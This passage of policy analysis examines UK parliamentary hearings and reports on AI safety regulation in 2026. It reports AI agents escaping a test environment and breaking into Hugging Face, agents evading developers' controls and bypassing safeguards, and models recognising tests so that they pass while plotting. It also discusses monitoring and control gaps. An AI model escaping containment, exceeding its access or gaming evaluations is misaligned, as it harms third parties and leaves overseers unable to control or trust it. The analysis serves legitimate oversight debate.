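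The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wanted AI systems to be checked before they reached the market. In its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it complained that regulators could not test systems before release or block those with unacceptable risks, that developers dealt with AISI voluntarily, and that AISI had no statutory power. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, explains that high-risk systems would need approval before they could be supplied or deployed. Everyone in the supply chain would have to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, depending on their role. Simple administrative tools would face lighter rules.

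Prior approval seems easiest for a system with one clear purpose. A regulator could give recruitment software thousands of matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name, then compare its decisions. A general-purpose model is much harder to approve because it has so many uses. The regulator would have to decide which abilities to test and what result to accept, and the Lords had heard in 2023 that it was difficult to agree on a pass mark.

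The committee wanted a single, independent AI regulator because the existing regulators left gaps and no single body coordinated them. Walden had argued for leaving AI to each profession's regulator, since good practice in tax advice differs from good practice in law. She was right that a specialist regulator is better at judging a tax adviser. But a tax adviser and a lawyer may use the same model, and neither profession's regulator is well placed to examine its developer. The case for a single regulator is therefore strongest for regulating the models themselves. Such a regulator would also need people who could test models, most of whom worked for AISI or the AI companies.

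The committee's summary cites no frontier test result. Its examples of harm are sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, software that reports workers for discipline without good reason, and facial recognition in public places. These harm particular people or groups, and evidence about them comes mostly from individual cases and studies of how organisations use the software, so a test of whether a model can hack a network would not have helped much. The committee's specialist adviser, Karen Yeung, was a professor of law, ethics and informatics, which suited the emphasis on such harms.

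One of the committee's most drastic recommendations was to ban the development and supply of very powerful AI that risked widespread and very serious harm. According to Rijo, the ban would cover systems with "the capacity to evade effective human control", and the committee mentioned superintelligence as an example. Even so, the report has no heading for catastrophic risk, whereas discrimination, privacy and redress each have one in the chapter on human rights.

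A precautionary argument could support such a ban without any test results, because proof of an irreversible disaster would come too late. But officials would still need a way to tell which models the ban covered. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had evaded OpenAI's controls, so on a broad reading the ban would cover models that already existed that summer. A narrow reading might cover only models that nobody could switch off, and testers could not safely check for that by letting a model try to resist shutdown. The committee left the precise list of banned practices to a public consultation, which would have to settle how broadly the ban applied.

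Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, was also promoting a similar ban. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, he introduced a private member's bill against superintelligence that the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that he was due to present it on 8 September, the day before the committee agreed its report. The government said a ban was not the right approach but that it was exploring narrower measures on national security. Lord Alton chaired both the hearings and the meeting that agreed the report, so it would be unfair to treat the committee's proposed ban as Sobel's personal project.

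The report came too early to take proper account of events over the summer. The Joint Committee on Human Rights acknowledged many high-profile developments since it finished taking evidence. It was encouraged that Narayan was still the AI minister, because this suggested that its evidence was still relevant. This was a reasonable inference for evidence about the law and government policy, which had changed little, but a weaker one for evidence about what AI could do, since the models had changed a great deal between February and September.

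The committee defined agents as "small, specialised pieces of software" that can work together towards goals set in advance. Some agents fit this description, but those that attacked Hugging Face ran on some of the most capable general-purpose models in the world and did things their operators had not intended. Readers who relied on the definition would have struggled to see why Onwurah was worried about agents.

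Privacy International says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the government's deadline to reply passed with no commitments from ministers. The campaign group, which had given evidence to the inquiry, and other organisations wrote to the Prime Minister and Narayan to complain.

### Liam Byrne's letter

Two days after the human rights report came out, Liam Byrne, the chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Narayan about the government's approach to AI regulation. Byrne was planning a hearing on trust and AI security. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that he had not sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the previous week, which Byrne had apparently asked about. He enclosed a copy of an article he had published in The Times.

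Narayan wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This was more open than his answer in February, when he saw no reason to change AISI's legal status, but he made no commitment. He mentioned no test result or incident in the letter. He welcomed the planned hearing and said he looked forward to meeting Byrne in October.

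## The Commons hearing on AI safety of 13 October 2026

Liam Byrne's committee questioned eleven witnesses about AI safety on the afternoon of 13 October 2026. It heard first from former insiders, then from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and finally from government officials. This order let MPs put the insiders' warnings to the companies immediately, and then ask officials what the government would do.

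### From jobs to safety

The Business and Trade Committee came to AI safety through its work on the economy. In July, it asked to meet AISI as part of an inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce. Unlike AISI, the committee had no tests of its own. On 7 September, it complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that its request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). During that time, the government had moved AISI to the Cabinet Office and AISI had dealt with the incident in its own testing, which may explain the delay.

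*Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Parliament also invited Jacob Coxon. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic that month and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He was not on the committee's witness list for 13 October.

When the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its invitations to the companies on 22 September, it still described the hearing as part of its work on the UK's economic strategy for AI. It said it might ask, for example, whether testing before release should be compulsory, whether companies would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and what would stop competition from lowering safety standards.

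These are good questions about policy, but none is about what a test found or what a company changed as a result. A company can prepare for them by agreeing a position with its lawyers. If the committee had asked each company for the most worrying result from its latest model, the company would have had to bring data or explain in public why it would not.

Time was also short. The first two panels each had an hour for four witnesses, or 15 minutes per witness including questions. In that time a witness could say whether testing should be compulsory, but could hardly explain how many attempts a tester made, which tools the model had and whether it detected that it was being tested.

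### The former insiders

Three of the four witnesses on the first panel had worked at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop and affect society. Steven Adler is chief scientist of Guidelight AI Standards, which he co-founded.

Geoffrey Irving had been AISI's chief scientist and had since co-founded an organisation called Resolution. He lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain among his earlier employers in an online profile. The witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) describes Aengus Lynch only as an AI researcher. The committee said it had heard from former employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so Lynch was presumably the former Anthropic employee.

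*AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026) reported several of the panel's claims that afternoon. None of the claims in the table was based on a test.

| Claim | Who made it | What it rested on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The industry's tolerance of risk is "catastrophically high" | Kokotajlo | His own judgement |
| Companies are building more powerful models without knowing how to control them | Kokotajlo | Expert opinion, which the summer's incidents partly supported |
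| OpenAI would not behave responsibly in creating superintelligence | Kokotajlo | Inside knowledge and a forecast of the company's behaviour |
| Staff felt pressure to play down their concerns, and some internal research and forecasts went unpublished as a result of company decisions | Kokotajlo | Inside knowledge |
| People at OpenAI resisted calling the technology "dangerous" | Adler | Inside knowledge |
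| An Anthropic employee saw a 5 percent chance of AI plotting against humanity | A former OpenAI researcher | Somebody else's opinion |

Kokotajlo's claim about unpublished research is the easiest to check. If OpenAI blocked a paper, there should be a draft and probably some messages explaining the decision. The company may have had ordinary reasons, such as poor quality or trade secrets. MPs could ask for a list of the safety papers OpenAI has stopped staff from publishing since 2023, with the reason for each. They would learn more from that than from another argument about whether the company was responsible.

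Kokotajlo's claim about risk tolerance is harder to check because he gave no figure. A company's tolerance would be the highest chance of disaster at which it would still release a model. To show that it was too high, a critic would need to know both that number and the limit society should accept. Kokotajlo could reasonably reply that the companies should supply the first number. Eight days earlier, representatives of the same four companies could not tell New York City Council how big the risk was, according to *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026). A company that can't estimate a risk can't show that it is keeping the risk within a limit. This gives Kokotajlo's complaint some support, but it doesn't show that the risk is high.

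Adler's evidence is useful mainly as history, because he left OpenAI in late 2024, well before the company built the agents that attacked Hugging Face. He told MPs that its culture might have changed since then. He also pointed out that whether a technology is dangerous does not depend on what a company calls it. The same is true of what critics call it. OpenAI's reluctance to use the word shows that the company cared about its image, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous its models were.

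Both men had given up jobs at one of the world's most valuable companies, which makes it less likely that they were exaggerating for money but doesn't make their forecasts accurate. People who leave a company over safety are also unrepresentative of its staff, because less worried colleagues mostly stay. MPs could reduce this problem by asking former employees what they had seen and when, and giving less weight to how worried they were.

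### What a 5 percent chance of plotting means

The 5 percent figure was the most striking number from the first panel, but one of the weakest pieces of evidence. MPs heard it second-hand, from a former employee of a different company. It also concerned whether AI was plotting, not whether a plot would succeed. An AI with harmful aims could lack the ability or opportunity to act on them.

Testing could in principle change such an estimate, but passing a test would lower it much less than failing would raise it. Suppose the chance that a model is plotting is 5 percent, that a plotting model would pass nine tests in ten because it recognised them as tests, and that a harmless model would fail one in a hundred by mistake. If the model passed a test, the chance that it was plotting would fall only to about 4.6 percent. If it failed, the chance would rise to about 34 percent. These inputs are invented,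 but they show why a company can't answer this kind of worry by reporting that its model passed.

Witnesses in New York had given much higher numbers, for different events. Coxon thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI on its current path. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of AI taking over human civilisation at about one in three, according to 高 in *“AI风险吹哨人”作证*. A person could consistently believe all three figures, because today's models might have a 5 percent chance of plotting while much more capable later models might have a far greater chance of escaping control. But a committee that listed the figures without saying what each referred to would make it seem that experts disagreed tenfold about the same thing.

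Kokotajlo, who also gave evidence in New York, raised a danger there that would remain even if companies solved the problem of control. He thought there was a realistic possibility that the people who controlled very powerful AI would use it to become dictators or oligarchs. Model evaluations cannot settle whether this will happen, because a model that passed every test of whether it follows instructions would be useful to a would-be dictator for that very obedience. The evidence would have to come from how companies are run and who can overrule their leaders.

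### The panel's best source on testing

Irving was the witness best placed to explain what government tests could and could not show. He knew AISI's methods from working there. He had since left government, so he could criticise policy more freely than current staff, though he probably still had to protect confidential findings.

He had earlier been cautious about the science in public. In *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution from his time at the institute, he discussed how fragile the theoretical understanding of machine learning remained even as models overtook experts on important security tasks, why current safety techniques might fall short, and efforts to develop stronger guarantees. The weak theory matters because, as John McDermid had told the Lords, testing alone can't give confidence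 in a system that can respond in so many ways.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came to rely heavily on this panel. In November it wrote that frontier AI was advancing faster than people could manage its risks, citing questions 6, 7, 13, 16 and 23 in a footnote. Questions that early in the hearing were almost certainly put to the first panel, so the evidence for one of the committee's main statements came from former insiders and independent researchers rather than from the companies or AISI's current staff.

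### The companies

Lord Booth-Smith spoke for Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon for OpenAI, Owen Larter for Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman for Meta. At least three of them worked in policy. Booth-Smith had been Rishi Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street when the government founded AISI, and Sherman had answered questions from the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February.

A head of policy can say what a company has promised and which laws it would accept, but is less likely to know why a test gave a particular result. The first panel had technical expertise because its members were researchers, but the companies sent policy people. The committee could have asked each company to also bring the person who ran its dangerous capability evaluations.

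Byrne summarised the companies' evidence as "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published this the next day, along with his comments on the other panels. He did not say which rules the companies disagreed about. As chair, he was also announcing an inquiry intended to propose new rules, so disagreement among the companies helped his case.

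The Lords had already noticed that developers of open and closed models each wanted rules that suited them. A limit on how quickly companies could improve their most advanced models would hurt the leaders and help those trying to catch up. A company might sincerely support both safety and the rule that most harms its rivals.

Anthropic had especially strong reasons to choose its public words carefully, whatever its staff believed about the risks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for companies to slow down together. *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* (Lloyd, 2026) reported that the company was also expected to start marketing its shares to investors in mid-October at the earliest, in a listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

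### Two rules the committee wanted to discuss

The committee planned to ask whether companies should decide for themselves if a model was powerful enough to need independent testing. A company's own tests would then determine whether anyone else tested the model. A developer that gave its model three attempts at a hacking task might record a failure where an outside tester who allowed three hundred would record a success. The developer would have a commercial reason to stop testing early, and could do so without being dishonest. Selecting models by size or cost, which the Lords had considered, would avoid this problem but would mean testing some harmless models.

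The committee asked whether companies would accept a duty to report deceptive behaviour, circumvented safeguards, unauthorised replication and evidence that human control might be failing. Some of these are likely to happen far more often than others. AISI had found a way round the safeguards of every system in its trends report, and users of popular chatbots try to do the same every day. If companies reported every successful attempt, a regulator would soon stop reading the reports. But every case of a model copying itself onto another company's computers without permission would warrant a report.

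A workable rule would therefore need a separate threshold for each kind of incident. For safeguards, companies might report only bypass methods that worked across many dangerous subjects or gave someone serious help with a weapon. They might report lesser failures as monthly totals, which would help a regulator notice a trend.

The companies could not easily argue that such a duty was unworkable. New York's governor had reportedly announced in September that AI companies would have to register with the state from November and report major safety incidents within 72 hours. A company that had prepared a report for New York could send a copy to London with little extra work. It was harder to say what UK officials would do with the report, since no British body had the power to stop a model's release.

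The committee also planned to compare what it heard about testing and incident reporting with the protections in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The hearing had a more immediate purpose than the earlier inquiries because MPs could try to amend this existing bill, while the AI bill that ministers had promised the earlier committees never came.

### The officials

De Zoete appeared at four o'clock with Cat Little, the most senior civil servant in the Cabinet Office, and Alexandra Jones, the director general for science, innovation and growth at the business department. Together they represented the institute that tests models, the department that runs it and the department that Byrne's committee formally oversees. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was not on the panel.

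According to Byrne, senior officials admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". Narayan had likewise kept every option open in his September letter. The answer was more damaging in October because it came just after the first panel's warnings, and more than two years after the government first promised binding requirements for the most powerful models.

Narayan's absence made it harder to find out what AISI itself wanted. Civil servants give evidence to select committees on behalf of ministers, and they are not supposed to argue publicly for a policy that ministers have not adopted. If ministers had not decided whether to give AISI legal powers, de Zoete could hardly tell MPs that it needed them. MPs could instead ask factual questions, such as how many times a developer had refused a request for access, how many days testers usually had before a release,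 and how often a developer had released a model without fixing a problem that AISI considered serious. The answers would show whether voluntary cooperation was working, and no official would have to give an opinion on it.

In September, a government statement quoted by Lloyd said that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful model, the previous week, ahead of its public release. A newspaper reported that Anthropic had declined that same month to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1. A committee that relied only on official statements would have heard about the GPT-6 Astra test but not the reported refusal.

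The timing of tests matters as well as access. If AISI did most of its work on GPT-6 Astra in the final week before release, OpenAI would have had little time to fix anything difficult. A filter that blocks certain answers can be changed in days, but retraining a model to stop it from breaking rules when it works as an agent may take much longer, and testers then have to check that the change worked. A model described as "tested before release" could therefore have been examined thoroughly and changed as a result, or only checked briefly once it was finished.

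The panels' most important disagreement was about whether to trust the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri described AISI as relying on the companies' goodwill. Kokotajlo had just told MPs that he left OpenAI because he no longer expected it to behave responsibly. He could be wrong about OpenAI, which had let AISI test its latest model. But if he was right, cooperation would be most likely to fail over a model that was both very profitable and very dangerous. Years of successful tests on less dangerous models would be poor evidence of what a company would do with such a model.

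### A measurement the committee could not see

On 27 November, Byrne asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's redacted October 2026 report on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had given internal data and documents to METR, the testing organisation that had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In her letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) summarised METR's main findings and said the company broadly agreed with them. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI to do research and development.

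If the earlier rate of progress is 1, the new rate is 2. If AI caused more than half of that increase, the rate without it would have been below 1.5. On METR's central estimates, AI had therefore increased the pace of improvement by at least a third. At twice the earlier rate, an advance that would have taken three years takes 18 months.

This is much stronger evidence about the speed of AI development than the former insiders' reported claims, because METR could examine a company's records. It is also narrower, because it covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a clear test of success. Models may be improving more slowly at work that is harder to assess. The finding does not show that AI can improve itself without people, or that the acceleration will continue.

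AISI was similarly careful in a letter it sent to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. Burnham read out part of the letter the next day, when Byrne asked him about self-improving AI (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). AISI told Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It considered it highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement.

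White said that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. Her argument is stronger than an appeal to trade secrecy alone, because details of how to speed up AI research could worsen the problem that worried MPs. But it is only an argument against publication, and committees can receive evidence in confidence.

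Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and writing that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies put competition ahead of public safety. That accusation goes further than the refusal justifies, since Anthropic had let METR see the data when it could have withheld it from everyone. His request was still reasonable, because without the missing passages MPs could not tell whether METR's estimate depended on many measurements or a few doubtful assumptions. Even with the passages, the committee would need a technical adviser to check the reasoning. AISI's staff would be an obvious choice if Anthropic agreed to let them see the passages.

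## The November 2026 Commons report on AI safety and security

Liam Byrne's committee agreed *Guardrails for growth* on 10 November 2026, four weeks after its hearing, and published it on 18 November. The committee told ministers that the UK's AI safety framework had ten "critical gaps". Seven of the committee's eleven members, including Byrne, were MPs from Labour, the governing party.

In 2024 the Lords asked for a few strong powers over the riskiest models and opposed extensive legislation aimed solely at language models. The MPs wanted much more. The gaps they identified include what a company does with a model before anyone outside can use it, who pays when a model causes harm, and how staff can report concerns.

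### Growth, trust and danger

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee begins its report with the economic benefits of AI. It cites OECD estimates that AI could raise UK labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year over the next decade. It converts these estimates into up to £38 billion of extra output each year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

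Both sums use the top of the range, so the £400 billion is a best case, as the committee correctly indicated by writing "up to". At 0.4 points a year, the same arithmetic gives about £12 billion a year and £120 billion after ten years.

The committee argues that the UK will get the most from AI only if people trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. In the opening of its account of the dangers, it gives no source for the first claim. Trust is also an awkward aim for safety policy. A law requiring companies to report incidents, even if it made AI safer, would probably lower trust at first because the public would hear about more incidents.

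In its summary, the committee mentions agents that broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards, but it does not say there which government systems it means. It must mean a case other than the obvious candidate, an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), because that attack happened the week after publication.

On misuse, the report relies on Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, who gave his annual threat update on the day of the hearing. He described rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. An intelligence chief is a good source on what such people want, but their interest does not show that a model would help them much. AISI's uplift study is better evidence of how much a model would help.

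The committee also points out that AI can find software flaws faster than people can, but that finding a flaw protects nobody until someone identifies the affected systems and installs a fix. The governor of the Bank of England had warned the Treasury Committee that a rush of fixes would itself cause failures.

The committee sees testing as a benefit as well as a safeguard. It thinks the UK could become a world leader in exporting AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for other people. British testing firms would profit from rules that require independent checks, just as the auditors who gave evidence to the Lords would have. Compulsory testing may still be right, but the committee should take these firms' financial interest into account when they recommend it.

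### Why the committee wanted five approaches

The committee thinks five approaches may all be necessary: targeted laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It asks the government for a strategy that explains how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together.

The Hugging Face break-in shows why the report did not choose just one approach. Under a law against misusing models, there would have been no obvious culprit, because OpenAI had not told its agents to attack anyone. Digital rights might have helped people claim compensation afterwards. A targeted rule on test environments could have prevented the break-in, but only if legislators had foreseen the danger.

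A general duty to prevent harm requires less foresight from Parliament, because each developer has to work out what could go wrong. British employers have owed their workers such a duty since 1974. But nobody knows exactly what the duty requires until a regulator or a court decides. After an accident, the argument would probably be about what a careful developer would have tested for, and published evaluations would help to settle it. If other companies had routinely checked whether agents could escape a similar environment, a company that had not would find it hard to defend itself.

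All of this would be British law, but OpenAI is an American company. The committee also wants a convention, mainly because it accepts that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. It published a call for evidence on a convention alongside the report.

### The ten gaps

The committee makes recommendations on each of the ten gaps it identifies, and in most cases the remedy is clear from the gap itself. The table lists each gap with some of the strongest evidence that was already public.

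| What the UK lacks | Evidence that bears on it | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definitions of acceptable harm, and risk thresholds | The government's chief scientific adviser told the Lords in 2023 that there were no warning indicators for catastrophic risks | Testimony |
| Statutory powers of access to models | Anthropic reportedly declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Press report |
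| Independent verification of safety claims | Google, Meta and Microsoft described their safety procedures to the human rights committee but gave no scores | Companies' accounts of themselves |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face | Incident |
| Evidence of safety before release | AISI found a way round the safeguards of every system in its trends report | Test result |
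| Mandatory incident reporting | Nobody can count the incidents that companies keep to themselves | Argument |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | None of three regulators questioned by the human rights committee could block a new AI product | Testimony |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | AISI found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks | Test result |
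| Liability and redress | The human rights committee objected that developers could pass responsibility to their customers | Legal argument |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Daniel Kokotajlo told MPs that OpenAI staff felt pressure to play down concerns | Testimony |

Only two of the ten rows contain a test result. This is a smaller weakness than it looks, because lawyers can tell from the statutes, but not from an evaluation, whether a minister has the legal power to stop a release. Test results matter more for deciding whether a new power is worth having and when to use it.

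Controls on internal use are the biggest advance on the Lords report. A company may use a model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments, long before selling it. The model may then have wide access to the company's systems and fewer filters than the version sold to customers. None of the powers the Lords had asked for would have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which took place during a test.

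A containment rule would also have to cover AISI, whose own test agents had targeted real people that summer. Parliament could hardly demand less of a government laboratory than of OpenAI, so someone outside AISI would need the authority to inspect its test environments.

British controls on internal use would apply to few of the leading developers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do most of their training in the United States. The UK could require evidence of good containment before a company sells a model in Britain, much as countries inspect foreign factories before importing medicines from them. That would give a company a reason to comply, at least if it planned to sell the model.

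Ministers may already have begun to address the gap in access. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that in mid-October the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. This would be a major change from February, when Kanishka Narayan saw no need to give AISI statutory powers.

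The clause was not yet law when the committee reported, so the gap remained. A power in a cybersecurity bill may also be too narrow. AISI tests whether models help with biological weapons and whether they follow instructions, and a company could argue that neither has much to do with network security. The clause would also need to specify whether testers get access to more than the finished chatbot.

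The same bill will require serious cyberattacks to be reported within 24 hours, as part of tougher rules for services such as hospitals and power companies. A victim can report that someone broke in and what they took, but it usually can't tell that an AI agent did it by mistake while trying to score well in a test. Only the developer has the records that would show this, so the gap the committee identified would remain unless developers also had a duty to report.

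With a power to halt deployment, the UK could order a company to stop offering a model to British customers, and a company that wanted to keep its other British business would probably obey. But an order would come too late for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing a growing number of these models, and that the models will probably spread quickly because they are cheap.

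The delay between closed and open models is a partial answer, because tests of the best closed models show roughly what anyone will be able to download about half a year later. Hospitals and banks could use that time to fix the weaknesses the tests exposed. Government departments could also refuse to buy products built on an open model that had failed AISI's tests, although this would not stop criminals from using the model.

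Liability rules can discourage testing if courts punish developers only for dangers they knew about. A company that ran a thousand tests and found a problem would be in a worse position than one that ran ten and found nothing. A legal duty to test would remove much of the advantage of testing less, which is a good reason to pair liability with rules on evidence before release.

Whistleblowers matter because outsiders can't ask for a test result they don't know exists. Kokotajlo, for example, has claimed that OpenAI left some internal research unpublished. Whistleblower protection would be most useful if it let staff take the research itself to AISI or a regulator, because MPs would then have less need to choose between a former employee's description of it and the company's denial.

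### What would count as proof of safety?

The committee complains of an "absence of safety-proof evidence before release". Filling that gap would shift the burden of proof to developers, as Stuart Russell urged the Lords to do in 2023. The committee's first gap has to be filled before this one, because a developer can't show that a risk is acceptable until somebody has decided what is acceptable. The committee wants the government to make that decision and answer to Parliament for it.

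Biological uplift shows how difficult the decision would be. Ministers might decide that models on general sale should not give novices as much help as they got in AISI's study of virus protocols. Or they might decide that laboratory work is the real obstacle, and base the limit on what novices can do there. AISI can measure both, but it cannot say how much extra risk the country should accept in return for better medical research.

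Ministers might require a developer to show that an agent breaks an important rule in fewer than one run in a thousand. At the usual 95 percent confidence, this would take about 3,000 test runs with no violations. An agent that met this standard could still break the rule up to 100 times a day if customers started 100,000 runs daily. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million runs with no violations. These calculations assume that the tests resemble real work and that the agent behaves the same way in both.

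Critics can therefore argue that evaluations are too immature to carry legal weight. Twelve days after the committee reported, AISI said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Models' growing ability to recognise tests also supports this argument.

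This is a strong objection to any rule that counts a model as safe if it passes its tests. It is a much weaker objection to a rule that lets a regulator act when a model fails, because bad results are more informative than good ones. The law could treat a serious failure as grounds for delay and a pass as one piece of evidence among several. A developer might also have to explain its design, monitoring and plans for a broken safeguard, as in the safety cases that John McDermid described to the Lords.

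A failed test can also be misleading. In July, some of AISI's agents misbehaved after AISI gave them faulty instructions. A company should not lose months of sales because of a tester's mistake, so it would need the right to see the test records and request a rerun. But showing the developer the questions would spoil them for later tests. An independent expert could instead check the disputed test in private, and the rerun could use new questions.

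The objection also doesn't apply to six of the ten gaps on the committee's list. Access to models, outside checks on companies' claims, containment, incident reporting, liability and whistleblower protection can all work without a legal pass mark. Ministers could act on these while researchers improved the tests needed to close the other four gaps.

### Separating the tester from the regulator

Someone would have to use these powers, and the committee stresses that AISI is not a regulator. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute had proposed a dedicated regulator four months earlier. This regulator would be able to compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identified harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute praised AISI's technical ability but described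 AISI as disconnected from regulatory action. The human rights committee had also asked for an independent AI regulator.

In a system built on these ideas, AISI would test a model and send its findings to the regulator. The regulator would compare them with the government's thresholds and decide whether the developer could release the model, had to change it first, or had to stop. Parliament could then question each body about its part. If a dangerous model was released, MPs could find out whether AISI had missed the danger in testing, the government had set too lenient a threshold, or the regulator had ignored a warning. They could not do this over the sexualised images from xAI's Grok.

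Separation would help AISI in two ways. Engineers at a company may speak more freely to researchers who cannot fine them. AISI would also face less pressure to find a model acceptable because ministers wanted a good relationship with its developer, or unacceptable because they wanted to look tough.

A regulator would be hard to staff because few people know how to evaluate frontier models. The committee warns that the government can't manage AI safety without the right skills. Without its own experts, the regulator would have to accept whatever AISI or the developer told it, but hiring them would probably mean taking some from AISI. The best compromise seems to be a small regulator that commissions tests from AISI and has enough specialists to question the results. It could share its powers over hospitals, banks and other established sectors with their existing regulators.

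### Would compulsion drive companies away?

The committee credits voluntary cooperation with making AISI's "invaluable work" possible and wants to protect that cooperation. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) described the institute in October as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew louder. The worry is that a law would give AISI access to the models but lose it developers' goodwill.

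Testing is much easier when companies cooperate willingly. A cooperative company can send a model three weeks early instead of on the last permitted day, let its engineers explain why the model behaves strangely instead of referring every question to a lawyer, and volunteer problems that AISI has not thought to look for. A statute can set a deadline and list what a company must hand over, but it can't easily make people helpful. A company that found the rules too burdensome could also launch its model in Britain months late, or never.

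But companies' cooperation with AISI was already unreliable. A legal duty might have got AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1, but it would have done less to prevent the 17 days that autumn when AISI had no early access after a request from the White House. An American company facing conflicting demands from the British and American governments would very likely obey the American one.

A duty that applied to every company could even make cooperation easier. Under the voluntary system, a company that gives AISI an extra month may fall a month behind a rival that gives it none. If both must allow the month, neither gains an advantage. Companies had also begun to ask for some kind of intervention. In the transcript Byrne published of the Prime Minister's evidence on 30 November, Burnham told MPs that even people in the leading labs were worried about how fast things were accelerating. The companies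 may not want this law, but a general boycott of British testing seems unlikely.

The best design may be a reserve power. AISI would continue to ask for models, and a regulator could order a company to provide one if it refused or delayed. Select committees work in a similar way, since witnesses in the UK take an invitation more seriously when the committee could order them to attend. The power would need to work quickly, because a six-month court case would not help if a company planned to release its model in two weeks.

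### An argument without a probability

The committee argues that models are improving quickly, that agents have already escaped control in several incidents, and that voluntary promises do not guarantee access, disclosure or action. It concludes that the government needs powers before something worse happens. It gives no probability of catastrophe in its summary or its opening account of the dangers. The committee lists loss of control alongside misuse and cyberattacks, whereas the Lords had put existential risk in a separate category and called wider concern about it exaggerated.

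The MPs avoided the main fault of the Lords report, which made vague forecasts based on very little evidence, by not claiming to know more than they did. The incidents in their report were also better evidence than most of what the Lords had, because by 2026 agents had done what witnesses in 2023 could only imagine.

But the likelihood still matters when ministers choose between measures. In an invented example, a reporting rule costs £10 million a year and would prevent one in ten catastrophes that each cost £10 billion. It would pay for itself if the chance of such a catastrophe were above 1 percent a year. A licensing system that prevented the same share but cost £500 million a year would pay for itself only if the chance were above 50 percent. Counting deaths as well would strengthen the case for both. An argument from uncertainty therefore works well for cheap precautions but poorly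 for expensive ones, and the committee's ten gaps include both kinds.

The committee's central claim, that frontier AI is advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks, also deserves more scrutiny, because researchers have a good measure of only one of the two speeds it compares. AISI can track how quickly models get better at hacking, but nobody has an equivalent measure for managing risk. The closest is the expert time needed to get round protections against biological misuse, which rose sharply between the two systems that AISI compared. That rise does not refute the committee's claim, because hours spent getting round protections cannot be compared directly with hours of hacking work.

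AISI's directors, who run the government's tests, were more careful than the committee in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* of 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). In a passage that Burnham read to MPs, they wrote that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They believed this but remained "highly uncertain". They treated it as a serious possibility, whereas the committee had treated it as established. The possibility alone would have been enough to support the committee's case for precautions.

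### Burnham's four guardrails

Burnham gave his first substantial answer on 30 November at the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of select committee chairs. He said that humans had to stay in control of AI and set out four principles. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) presents them as guardrails for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which the UK hopes to reach during its G20 presidency in 2027. Byrne told him that the principles echoed much of his committee's report, and the two do overlap.

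| Burnham's guardrail | Nearest gaps in the committee's list | What he left open |
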